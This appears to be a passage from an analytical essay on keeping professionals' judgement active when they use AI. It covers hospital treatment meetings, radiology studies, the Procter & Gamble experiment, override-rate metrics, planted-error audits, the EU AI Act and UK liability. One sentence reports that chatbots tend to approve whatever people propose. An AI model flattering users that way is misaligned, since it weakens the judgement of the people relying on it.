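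Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that doctors should have to confirm an AI's recommendation explicitly before it enters the medical record, and that disagreeing with it should be easy. This proposal is untested. Having to confirm would make doctors stop before accepting, but if accepting takes a paragraph and rejecting takes one click, tired doctors will reject advice they should have followed. Asking for a one-line reason either way avoids that bias. Gitau would also let the system withhold an answer when its confidence is low, which would direct doctors' effort to the cases that need it.

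Extra effort makes most sense where people could disagree about the aim or a mistake would be hard to undo. Both are true of the treatment decision for the 78-year-old man, but neither is true of most of the measurements that lead up to it.

### The hospital meeting as a procedure

The procedure below is an invented example that combines these ideas for the three specialists. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the last column shows how little evidence supports some of its parts.

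| Step | What the specialists do | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the criteria | Settle what the treatment is for, with the AI's output hidden | No |
| 2. Write individual views | Note a preferred treatment and what would change it | Partly. Everett and colleagues tested it with single doctors and found no gain in accuracy over seeing the AI first |
| 3. Show the AI's output | Read it only after the AI has answered without seeing their views | Partly. The same trial tested the order, but not hiding the views from the AI |
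| 4. Discuss disagreements | Start where the views differ, and ask the AI for the case against its own answer | Partly. Chiang and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate, but not with doctors |
| 5. Record the reasons | Write why they chose the treatment, then let software check the note for slips | The check only. Agweyu and colleagues found better plans but no reliable effect on patients |
| 6. Review later | Compare the first views, the decision and how the man is living | No |

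The oncologist starts by reading out the family doctor's letter, and the three agree to aim for a long life in which the man can still look after himself at home. They add that an operation wouldn't meet this aim if it left him with a stoma he couldn't manage alone, even if it helped him live longer.

Each specialist then writes two lines without showing the others. The surgeon prefers an operation, unless the patient's hands are too weak to change a stoma bag. The oncologist prefers radiotherapy with chemotherapy, unless the patient is too frail to finish the course. The radiologist has no preference yet, but notes that the tumour looks lower than she expected from the referral. If they had spoken in turn, she might not have mentioned this after the surgeon sounded sure.

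The specialists only now see that the AI recommends surgery, with a confidence figure of 93 per cent. Seeing this an hour earlier might have ended the discussion. Having written down their own criterion, they can see that the figure covers predicted survival but not whether the patient could live alone afterwards. They don't count the recommendation as a fourth vote. They ask the AI for the strongest evidence against surgery for a man who lives by himself, and the output includes a note about arthritis that none of them had read.

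They now have two disagreements to settle. The radiologist can settle the one about the tumour's height by measuring it again. Nobody in the room knows whether the patient can manage a stoma bag, so they ask a specialist nurse to try one with him and find out how he feels about it. That delays the decision by a few days, which his condition allows.

If the specialists still choose surgery, the surgeon writes down the aim, the best argument against operating and why they went ahead. She does the same if they depart from the AI's recommendation. The software then checks the note against the patient's records for errors such as a missed allergy, but the specialists don't treat a clean result as approval of the plan.

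Six months later, they review the case. They ask whether he is living at home as they intended, and whether their first notes anticipated the difficulties he has met. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis gives some reason to expect this to help. It found that people and AI did better when the people found out which answers were right, although they got that feedback far sooner.

A team couldn't do all this for every patient. The specialists could still write their two lines each time, then go straight to the record if their three views match the AI's answer and nobody disputes the aim. Their agreement is much better evidence when they have written separately than when they have simply agreed with what is on a screen. This shortcut would leave them more time for patients like this one, about whom they disagree.

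## Do findings from classrooms hold in professional practice?

Parts of that procedure rest on experiments with students, or with volunteers doing simple tasks. Their findings can carry over to professional practice if whatever caused them also operates there. Students who got answers from GPT-4 probably did worse in their exam because the answers spared them practice they needed. AI should harm a junior doctor's learning in the same way if it spares her practice she needs, but it shouldn't harm the skills of a radiologist who already measures tumours well and still does it often enough to stay good at it.

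For a classroom finding to hold in professional practice, its measure of success must also matter there. An exam taken without AI tests what a school set out to teach, but it is less useful to a hospital unless the doctors there will have to work without the AI, catch its mistakes or train their successors.

### How a workplace differs from a classroom

The table compares typical cases, and there are many exceptions. For example, a programmer whose code fails within seconds gets faster feedback than a teacher could give. The last column gives the expected effect of each difference on its own, based on reasoning rather than measurement.

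| | Most classrooms | Most professional work | Expected effect at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning | A good result | Better work with AI counts as success even if nobody learns from it |
| Expertise | Learners often can't tell that an answer is wrong | Experts sometimes can | Less harm from wrong answers, but more rejection of right ones |
| Rank | Classmates are roughly equal | Senior people lead | Less negotiation, with or without an AI |
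| Time pressure | A lesson of fixed length | A queue of cases | Less checking of the AI's output |
| Feedback | Marks within days | Outcomes after months or years, if ever | Slower learning about when to trust the AI |
| Accountability | A poor grade | A harmed patient, a complaint or a lawsuit | More independent checking |

Expertise and accountability should make professionals' judgement harder to displace than students', but time pressure and poor feedback should make it easier to displace. A hospital therefore can't assume that the classroom findings apply in full, or dismiss them because its staff are experts.

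### When radiologists and the AI disagreed

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month observation of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. One department diagnosed lung cancer, another diagnosed breast cancer, and the third assessed children's bone age (how mature the skeleton is). Each had an AI tool that gave answers without reasons. The radiologists formed their own view before looking at the AI's, and the two differed in most cases.

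When the software circled a spot the lung radiologists hadn't marked, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One found three unexpected circles, accepted two and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "interrogating" the AI, and it regularly led the radiologists to change their first opinion.

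The other two departments mostly ignored the AI. Each breast radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients a day, spending under three minutes on each, and had come to expect marks on harmless tissue. The bone-age software gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, but the radiologists' reference book had only one picture for each year of age. They also had only one hand X-ray to re-examine, and a second look seldom changed their minds.

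Time pressure did reduce checking, as predicted in the table, but it led the breast radiologists to dismiss the AI, whereas the specialists in the four-minute meeting went along with it. The order of work may explain the difference. The radiologists already had an answer when they saw the AI's, so ignoring it was the quickest way to finish. Accepting the AI's answer is quicker for someone who doesn't have one yet.

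Accountability kept radiologists from relying on the AI's all-clears. One breast radiologist explained that if an area looked worrying, nobody could cancel a biopsy because the software had classified it as normal. This caution protects patients when the AI misses a cancer, but it also means that patients are still tested when the all-clear is correct. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back about an area that the AI hadn't marked, and a colleague then judged it benign. The AI may have been right, but the hospital had no long-term information on her health to show whether it was.

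Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when experts don't engage with an AI's answers, the arrangement is closer to automation than to collaboration. That is fair when people accept the answers without thinking, but it doesn't fit most of what happened in these departments. A radiologist who reads the mammogram and then ignores the software has made the decision herself and got nothing from the tool. The study can't show whether the lung radiologists became more accurate, or which of the many differences between the departments mattered most.

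### Does the benefit last when the AI is gone?

Professionals can do better work while they have AI, as the students in the Turkish mathematics classes did. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues tested this at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025).

The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 employees, who spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

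Pairs without AI scored about 6 per cent higher than individuals without it. Individuals and pairs with AI both scored about 10 per cent higher than individuals without it, so one person with a chatbot did at least as well as two people without one. The chatbot raised pairs' scores less than individuals' scores, and that gain for pairs could be due to chance.

People with AI could also work further from their own field. When working alone without AI, researchers leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards marketing ones, but the two groups produced a similar mix when they used it. Employees who seldom developed products did about as well alone with AI as teams that included a regular product developer.

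The Procter & Gamble experiment didn't give employees another problem to solve without the chatbot, so it can't show what they had learned. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ask whether AI helps people gain knowledge outside their field or only gives them temporary access to it. The difference might not matter to Procter & Gamble as long as the chatbot keeps working and someone can still recognise a bad proposal.

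The trial of engineers learning a programming library included a quiz without AI, and its result supports the classroom finding for professionals who are learning something new. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results, so it remains unproven that AI weakens unassisted work in skills professionals already have.

One episode from the lung department shows why AI may affect existing skills differently. When the AI's results failed to load, a radiologist messaged and phoned the technician, then worked on another case while she waited. After learning that the system was down, she went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the AI. She had come to depend on it, but at least that afternoon, losing it made her look more carefully. The Polish doctors may have looked less carefully when they worked without AI.

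The Procter & Gamble results also give less reason to worry about overconfidence than some experiments with learners do. Employees with AI were 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, even though their work was better on average. But nobody asked the employees whether they had learned how to write a proposal, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed if they hadn't.

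### Would questions from an AI protect an expert's thinking?

Evidence from education favours AI that holds back the answer and gets the learner to produce it. None of the professional studies discussed so far gave one group of experts an AI that asks questions and a similar group an AI that gives answers, then compared how well they reasoned without it. The assistant for Spanish family doctors suggested questions as well as diagnoses, so its results can't separate their effects. These studies therefore neither confirm nor contradict the classroom finding for professionals.

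Experts may well have judgement to protect when they work with AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a study at Procter & Gamble, participants had to come up with five ideas and choose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose the idea that raters scored highest about half the time, while people with AI did so only about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for choosing at random. The paper suggests two possible reasons: chatbots tend to approve of whatever people propose, and people may understand an idea less deeply if an AI helped to develop it.

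This is the closest the experiment comes to testing judgement, but the explanations are speculative. Some participants may not have consulted the AI when choosing. The ideas people chose with AI were still better on average, because all five ideas had started from a higher level. The tradeoff is worth accepting for a company that needs the best proposal now, but it is more of a concern if the company wants managers who can tell good proposals from mediocre ones.

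Whether questions would help depends partly on expertise. Asking "What have you assumed?" may remind a student of a step she forgot, but it may only delay a surgeon who went through that step an hour ago. Under time pressure, the surgeon would soon learn to click past it. She might still benefit from a question outside her speciality, such as whether the patient's hands are strong enough to change a stoma bag.

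The radiology cases suggest that making an AI's answer easier to question may help experts more than having the AI ask them questions, though this also needs a test. In the lung department, people questioned the AI, and a CT scan gave them many ways to find an answer. The bone-age radiologists wanted to know which bones the software was using. Lebovitz and colleagues found that its underlying method could produce a map of the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to each result, but the hospital's version didn't include one.

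### Does an AI change who steers a professional team?

University students directed and encouraged one another individually far more often when an agent that asked questions joined their groups. Prompts did little to improve how groups of trainee teachers regulated their work. Evidence for working professionals is missing, although the Procter & Gamble experiment is suggestive.

Without AI, the pairs' proposals fell into two clusters, one technical and one commercial. With AI, most proposals fell in between. *The Cybernetic Teammate* interprets this as a sign that one partner's perspective often dominated without AI, and that the partners contributed more equally with it.

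A simpler explanation is that the balance could have come from the chatbot, since individuals with AI also produced balanced proposals and had no partner to dominate or defer to. Many participants, in pairs as well as alone, kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposal. A pair who accepted the AI's balanced text may look as if they had negotiated a compromise. But keeping most of the AI's sentences doesn't prove that participants accepted them passively, since they could have spent an hour steering the chatbot towards text they wanted.

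The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations, so someone could settle this by coding who set the goals and who checked the work, as Zhang and colleagues did with students. Even then, the results might not apply to a hospital team, where a surgeon outranks her trainee. The partners in this study were closer in rank, more like classmates. Most pairs were strangers meeting online for a day, and the study excluded people above a certain seniority. One partner, chosen at random, shared a screen and submitted the proposal, and it made no detectable difference whether this was the researcher or the commercial partner.

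Rank affects how far a team shares regulation. *Putting self-regulated learning in context*, a paper on medical education, describes co-regulation as "unevenly distributed" and shared regulation as "evenly distributed". On a ward round, a senior doctor may set the goal, question the juniors and decide when the team should change course, which leaves little shared regulation for an AI to disrupt. The AI might instead weaken the senior doctor's guidance if juniors ask it what they used to ask her, or it might give them grounds to challenge her.

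Research on how medical teams regulate their work could show which is more likely, but much of it concerns students' own learning. Bransen, Govaerts and colleagues interviewed 11 medical students about how other people influenced their learning during hospital placements, and concluded that students' self-regulation in the workplace always involves co-regulation (*Beyond the self*, 2019). Bransen, Driessen and colleagues followed this with a study of students' social networks (*How medical students co-regulate their learning in clinical clerkships*, 2022). In a commentary on the interview study, Nieboer and Huiskes call for researchers to analyse interactions as they happen (*The regulation of learning in clinical environments*, 2020). That would matter even more with an AI present, because people may not remember who first raised a doubt.

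*Self-regulated and socially shared regulation of learning in adaptive collaborative educational environments* (Ikram, Yasmeen and Fayyaz, 2026) reviewed 31 studies published up to 2024. Only two focused on the health professions, and both were theoretical. But the review covered only education, and its search required terms such as "adaptive learning" or "intelligent tutor". It could easily have missed research on ordinary clinical teams, or on emergency teams practising in a simulator, so it shows a gap only in the research it searched, not in medical research as a whole.

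*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, describes a simulation study that bears directly on joint monitoring. In the study, 80 teams of students diagnosed simulated patients. Their accuracy ranged from 23 to 74 per cent, while their confidence ranged from 71 to 86 per cent. Talking as a team narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but didn't close it. Students might lose some of this benefit if an AI gave a confident answer before they talked, but the study as described didn't test this.

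Classroom findings about regulation may transfer most easily to pair programming. Golrang and Sharma studied it as a way of learning, but it became popular as a way of working in software development. The two programmers can be fairly equal in rank, and they quickly learn from a failed test that something is wrong. In both respects, they are more like a student group than the people at the hospital meeting are. A software company could repeat the experiments with its own staff and add a later session without the feedback.

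### SCAN: dividing tasks with AI in medical training

Medical trainees are both students and professionals, because they have to learn while looking after patients. Tsim and colleagues propose a framework called SCAN to help them decide how to use AI for a particular task. It extends the "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The table shows the four categories that SCAN stands for, with examples from the paper.

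| Category | What the trainee knows | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Too little to do the task or check the result | Does the task | A first-week student gets a first list of possible diagnoses for an unfamiliar case |
| Complement | Enough to direct and check the AI | Extends what the trainee can do | A senior trainee has it draft parts of a complex discharge plan |
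| Aid | Part of what the task requires | Supports the trainee's own reasoning | A third-year student compares its suggestions with her findings in a patient with chest pain |
| Non-negotiable | Part of it, but needs a human expert's help | Nothing | A second-year student works out possible causes of chest pain with a supervisor |

A task should move between categories as the trainee learns. Someone who starts by relying on the AI's answer should later use the AI as an aid and eventually direct it. This accommodates trainees who are ready for AI on one task but not on another, which a single rule for a whole year group can't do.

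Tsim and colleagues argue that much of what teachers call misuse is misclassification of the task. A trainee who could have worked through part of a diagnosis may hand it all to the AI and never acquire the skill. Another may overrate her knowledge and believe she is checking the AI when she can't recognise its errors. She may then learn those errors as facts, which Tsim and colleagues call "mis-skilling". If trainees are misjudging the task rather than breaking a rule, teaching should help them more than surveillance would.

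Findings from students and professionals broadly agree on the narrower point that learning from bad AI output is dangerous. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw none, and their confidence stopped matching their accuracy. The trial of doctors in Pakistan points to the same danger.

Nobody has tested SCAN itself. Tsim and colleagues acknowledge this and propose following medical students for three years to see whether those who classify tasks well go on to reason better. They also propose a randomised trial of two kinds of training, one for trainees who hand over too much and another for those who overrate their ability to check. Each should help only the trainees whose mistake it targets. If both helped everyone equally, their claim that these are separate problems would be wrong.

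The categories need work before anyone can run that trial, because if two supervisors can't agree on where a task belongs, they can't fairly mark a trainee's choice as wrong. The first-week student may hand her list of diagnoses to the AI, but the second-year student must draw up a similar list without it, and the framework gives no clear rule for telling the cases apart. The paper also lists formatting a discharge summary as suitable for substitution when the trainee has mastered it, although its definition of substitution requires her to lack the knowledge.

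SCAN also poorly explains the result of Goh and colleagues' trial, in which doctors gained little from GPT-4. Tsim and colleagues suggest that diagnosis encouraged the doctors to offload the work and engage passively. But the doctors scored well below GPT-4 alone, which is hard to explain if they simply passed the cases to it.

Under the framework, beginners must also judge what they don't know, which they do badly. In a study the paper cites, at least 95 per cent of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their performance with virtual patients. Tsim and colleagues therefore want supervisors to check the trainee's choice at first and step back as she improves. A supervisor would ask why she used the AI as she did, then have her reconstruct the reasoning behind its answer and say where it might fail.

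A junior doctor at the hospital meeting could face the same two requests. The first would be to explain why she looked at the AI's recommendation before or after forming her own. The second would be to argue for surgery and say what could make it the wrong choice for a man who lives alone. Her supervisor could learn a good deal from her answers without deciding which of the four categories the task belongs in.

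## How can an organisation check that people are still judging?

A supervisor can learn a lot by questioning one trainee, but a hospital can't question every doctor about every decision. The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which people depart from the AI's advice. A manager can't safely conclude from a rate near zero that nobody is thinking, or from a moderate rate that somebody is.

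### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and two teams each override it 100 times.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 80 | 10 |
| Correct answers rejected | 20 | 90 |
| AI errors accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Final decisions that are right | 960 (96%) | 820 (82%) |

Both teams override the AI in 10 per cent of cases. This matches the AI's error rate, so both would look ideal on a manager's dashboard. But Team B would expect the same result if it chose 100 cases at random and reversed the AI's answer in each. A team that accepted every answer would have an override rate of zero and get 90 per cent of cases right, which is more than Team B.

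Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. If the rate halves over a year, the AI may have improved, staff may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking its output.

Managers can also influence how often staff override an algorithm. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* describes a US lawsuit over an algorithm that predicts how many days of care a patient will need. According to the newsletter, internal documents showed that the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the algorithm set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. Under a rule like that, staff may follow predictions they disagree with, so a low override rate doesn't show that they agree with the algorithm. The court has not yet decided whether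 the allegations are true.

### What to measure instead

Five other measures say more about judgement, though each costs more to collect.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides split by whether the AI was right | Whether people can tell good advice from bad | Someone has to establish the right answer |
| Planted errors | Whether people notice a wrong answer or a missing alert | Patients are at risk if one slips through |
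| Periodic work without AI | What people can still do alone | Patients may go without the AI's help |
| Recorded reasons | Whether someone formed a view, and when | Writing takes time, and the reasons may be boilerplate |
| Samples of meetings, coded for who did what | Who set the goal and who checked the answer | Coding is slow, and people may behave differently when recorded |

Splitting the overrides gives the two quantities in the accuracy formula. Team A follows 98 per cent of the AI's correct advice and overrides 80 per cent of its wrong advice, while Team B follows 90 per cent and overrides 10 per cent. A hospital can estimate these rates from a sample of the 1,000 cases. If independent experts reviewed 20 overrides from each team, they would probably agree with Team A about 16 times and with Team B about twice. They should also review cases in which the team accepted the AI's answer,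 because these include the AI errors that the team missed. In 100 accepted cases from each team, they would probably find about two errors for Team A and ten for Team B.

The experts need a random sample, and complaints and appeals don't provide one. The UnitedHealth lawsuit alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so 90 per cent isn't the algorithm's error rate, although many people quote it as one.

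Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. Gitau gives the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by whether plasma cells make up at least 10 per cent of the bone marrow. Experienced specialists can classify the same borderline cell differently, and a majority vote hides their disagreement. An audit could report such cases separately instead of counting them as mistakes by the doctor or the AI.

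Planted errors avoid that problem, because whoever plants an error knows the answer. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A hospital could occasionally alter an AI result and tell the doctor as soon as she has answered, before anyone acts on it. It should sometimes delete an alert as well as add a false one, since a missing alert is harder to notice. The hospital could make its planted errors nearly as rare as real ones, unlike those in the experiments on automation bias.

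When errors are rare, it takes a long time to collect enough of them to measure how often people catch them. If a radiologist catches 16 out of 20 errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent, so a department should pool its results and avoid ranking individuals. Doctors who expect planted errors may also start rejecting good advice, which the hospital would notice only if it also tracked how often they did so.

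To plant an error in the choice between surgery and radiotherapy, someone must first decide which is right. A simulated case could come closer to testing how people make that choice. Its file might include a letter about the patient's dread of depending on others, along with an AI recommendation that doesn't take the letter into account. The hospital could then see whether anyone at the meeting brings up the letter.

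An organisation can measure unassisted performance by having staff periodically work without AI, as the colonoscopy studies did by switching the software off. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28 to 22 per cent, a hospital would need roughly 800 unassisted colonoscopies before the change and 800 after it. Because the method needs so many procedures, it can assess a department's doctors as a group but reveals little about any one of them. For tumour measurements, radiologists could use old scans with known answers, so no patient would lose the AI's help.

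A cheaper check is to read the reasons staff record for their decisions. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises organisations to build staff confidence in documenting their clinical reasoning alongside AI use, and to keep records of which tools and versions were in use at a given time. A reason is most informative if the software timestamps it before the AI's output appears. A doctor who writes it afterwards may only be justifying her acceptance of the output, and a language model can write a fluent justification for her in seconds. An auditor could check whether the note mentions anything about the patient that the AI's output doesn't, such as a surgeon's concern that a 78-year-old man's hands might be too weak to change a stoma bag.

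Recordings of meetings offer the most direct evidence of who chose the goal. Two coders could listen to a random sample and note who first named an aim, whether the AI's output was already on the screen, and who first questioned it. They should use the stricter rule from research on school groups, under which replying "okay" to a proposal doesn't count as negotiating. Recording discussions of patients' cases raises confidentiality problems, and specialists may argue more when they know someone is listening. Researchers developed these methods with students, so a hospital would also have to check whether the codes predict anything about its decisions.

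Few hospitals could run all five measures for every tool. A random review and a few planted errors would cover most of what matters for the tumour measurement. The treatment decision has no agreed right answer, so the hospital would have to rely on written reasons and an occasional recorded meeting.

### Failures that nobody can see one case at a time

Doctors can judge each case carefully and still not notice that their AI performs badly. A clear example is the Epic Sepsis Model, software that American hospitals used for sepsis warnings.

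Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would give the patient with sepsis the higher score about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, it detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases.

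About 7 in every 100 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 18 of the 100, but only about two of those patients had sepsis. It raised no alert for the other five.

A doctor on the ward could see each of the 16 false alarms as reasonable caution. The five missed cases were scattered among 82 patients without an alert, and a doctor who spotted one from the patient's fever and blood pressure had no particular reason to check what the software had done. To discover that the model was missing two-thirds of cases, someone had to list every patient with sepsis, with or without an alert, and compare the list with the model's scores. Sánchez draws a similar distinction: a doctor can recognise an output that plainly contradicts the patient's condition, but routine use did not reveal that this model's risk estimates had become unreliable across patients as a group.

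A gradual decline in an AI's accuracy is also hard for one person to notice. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 to 85 per cent. In 100 cases, a doctor would expect 15 errors instead of 10, but an AI that was still 90 per cent accurate would make 15 or more about one time in 14. In 1,000 cases, the hospital would expect 150 errors instead of 100, and an AI that was still 90 per cent accurate would almost never make that many.

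Pooling cases can also hide a failure. Gitau points out that software could classify bone marrow cells well on average but fail on an unusual form most common in aggressive disease. The hospital therefore has to give someone the time and data to break the results down by type of patient. Regulators are moving in this direction. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* summarises the 44 recommendations that the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published in September 2026. They shift the focus from a tool's initial approval to monitoring it throughout its use, which would mean more work for hospitals.

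### What does Article 14 require?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including many diagnostic ones. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

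Most of this concerns what overseers are able to do, so both Team A and Team B might comply. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, since even physicians trained to assess AI output followed bad advice. But the word "effectively" could set a demanding standard. If an audit showed that overseers caught only 10 of an AI's 100 errors, a developer or hospital would struggle to call the oversight effective.

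An amending law that came into force in July 2026 gives organisations more time to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as software that marks exams or selects job applicants. They start on 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices.

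### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies call for. He thinks such policies can do harm by legitimising systems that nobody should have bought. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by saying that a person checks its output, then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

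The four-minute meeting shows how this could happen in a hospital. Its managers could truthfully tell a regulator that three specialists review every recommendation.

Green would instead require the agency to justify the system before adopting it, by showing that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and producing evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

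The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts much of the diagnosis in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He agrees that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and he finds that the AI Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective. But he thinks institutions can be designed around fallible overseers by adding more checks on them, much as democracies limit and check the people who hold office.

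People can still oversee AI in some cases. The lung radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study examined the marks that surprised them and accepted some but not others. Human overseers can also stop a system on the spot, which a committee that approved it a year earlier can't do. Green could accept both points, because he objects to treating a person's presence as proof of safety and doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

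Green has the better argument about the burden of proof. A hospital that relies on its specialists to catch an AI's errors can test them with planted errors before it buys the system. If they catch few, it needs a different safeguard or a different system.

The test should take place under ordinary working conditions. *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, an article in the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, argues that a doctor can supervise a tool only if she understands its limits and has the time and authority to reject its recommendation. The breast radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study were short of time. Staff working to the alleged UnitedHealth target might have lacked the authority even if they had enough time.

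### What do professional bodies ask for?

Professional bodies have mostly reminded individuals that they are responsible for their work. In August 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority warned solicitors in England and Wales that they remain accountable for their work however they prepare it. It also told firms to have controls in place. The regulator received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Legal Cheek's *SRA warns over AI misuse following rise in blunders* (2026). In one widely reported case, the firm Pinsent Masons cited an insolvency rule that didn't exist after a junior lawyer relied on AI research. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, has since told its members to keep up their own competence too, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*.

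These 42 reports probably reveal little about how often AI displaces lawyers' judgement. A judge or an opponent can expose an invented rule by looking it up, but a weak argument that a lawyer adopts from an AI without thinking looks much like one she thought of herself.

NHS Resolution tells clinicians to "always" check an AI's result before making a clinical decision. That is sensible when checking is quick, but a busy doctor can't keep it up when checks are slow and rarely find an error. If a hospital gives this instruction without allowing time for the checks, the doctor takes the blame and the patient is no safer. Green warned about a similar problem.

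### Who is liable when the advice is wrong?

In England, two court rulings set the test for medical negligence. Under *Bolam*, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. *Bolitho* adds that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. In guidance updated in September 2026, NHS Resolution states that both still apply when doctors use AI, but that no case has yet clarified how. It expects disputes over whether a clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply her own judgement.

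Since *Bolam* depends on what other doctors would accept, the standard could shift as their habits do. If most radiologists came to trust an AI's all-clears, one who did the same could defend herself more easily, unless a court thought the practice illogical. A hospital's own audit would then matter a great deal, because it could show whether that trust was reasonable.

Avoiding AI isn't a safe choice either. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, issued a statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026), the statement concludes that a professional can be at fault for not using AI if a competent colleague in the same field would have used it. A doctor could therefore face a claim for following bad AI advice, rejecting good AI advice or not consulting AI at all.

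*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, concludes that NHS trusts using AI have a non-delegable duty of care, meaning they stay responsible even when they hand the task to someone else. NHS Resolution thinks patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation than the developer. Its schemes cover negligence claims even if an employee used AI outside approved processes, but they don't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

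The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, is more worried. It warns that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system because the law doesn't clearly treat such systems as products (New Law Journal, *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*). NHS indemnity would reduce the cost to an employed doctor, but she would still have to go through the investigation.

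Courts have had little chance to settle these questions. In the late summer of 2026, a law firm writing in Mondaq's *The Next Wave* was not yet seeing "a raft of claims" over AI against professional businesses. Insurers of US lawyers interviewed for The Daily Record's *AI hasn't triggered flood of legal malpractice claims, but insurers watching* (2026) had also seen few direct claims. Asharq Al-Awsat describes two lawsuits by American patients over TruDi, a system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are and that gained AI features in 2021. Both patients had strokes after an artery was injured during surgery. The manufacturer's owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries.

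The small number of legal claims isn't good evidence that people are supervising AI well. NHS Resolution notes that harm from some AI devices may not become clear for several years, and a patient may never learn that an AI influenced the decision. An organisation that relied on lawsuits to detect displaced judgement would learn of it late, and only in cases that ended badly.

An organisation may also be unable to reconstruct what happened. *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), by the law firm Weightmans, lists questions that a coroner might ask after a death, including whether the AI's output was advice or effectively the decision. After the four-minute meeting, the hospital could produce a recommendation, a confidence figure of 93 per cent and a signature, none of which would answer that question. If each specialist had written two lines on what they thought before the recommendation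 appeared, the coroner could compare those notes with what they decided afterwards.
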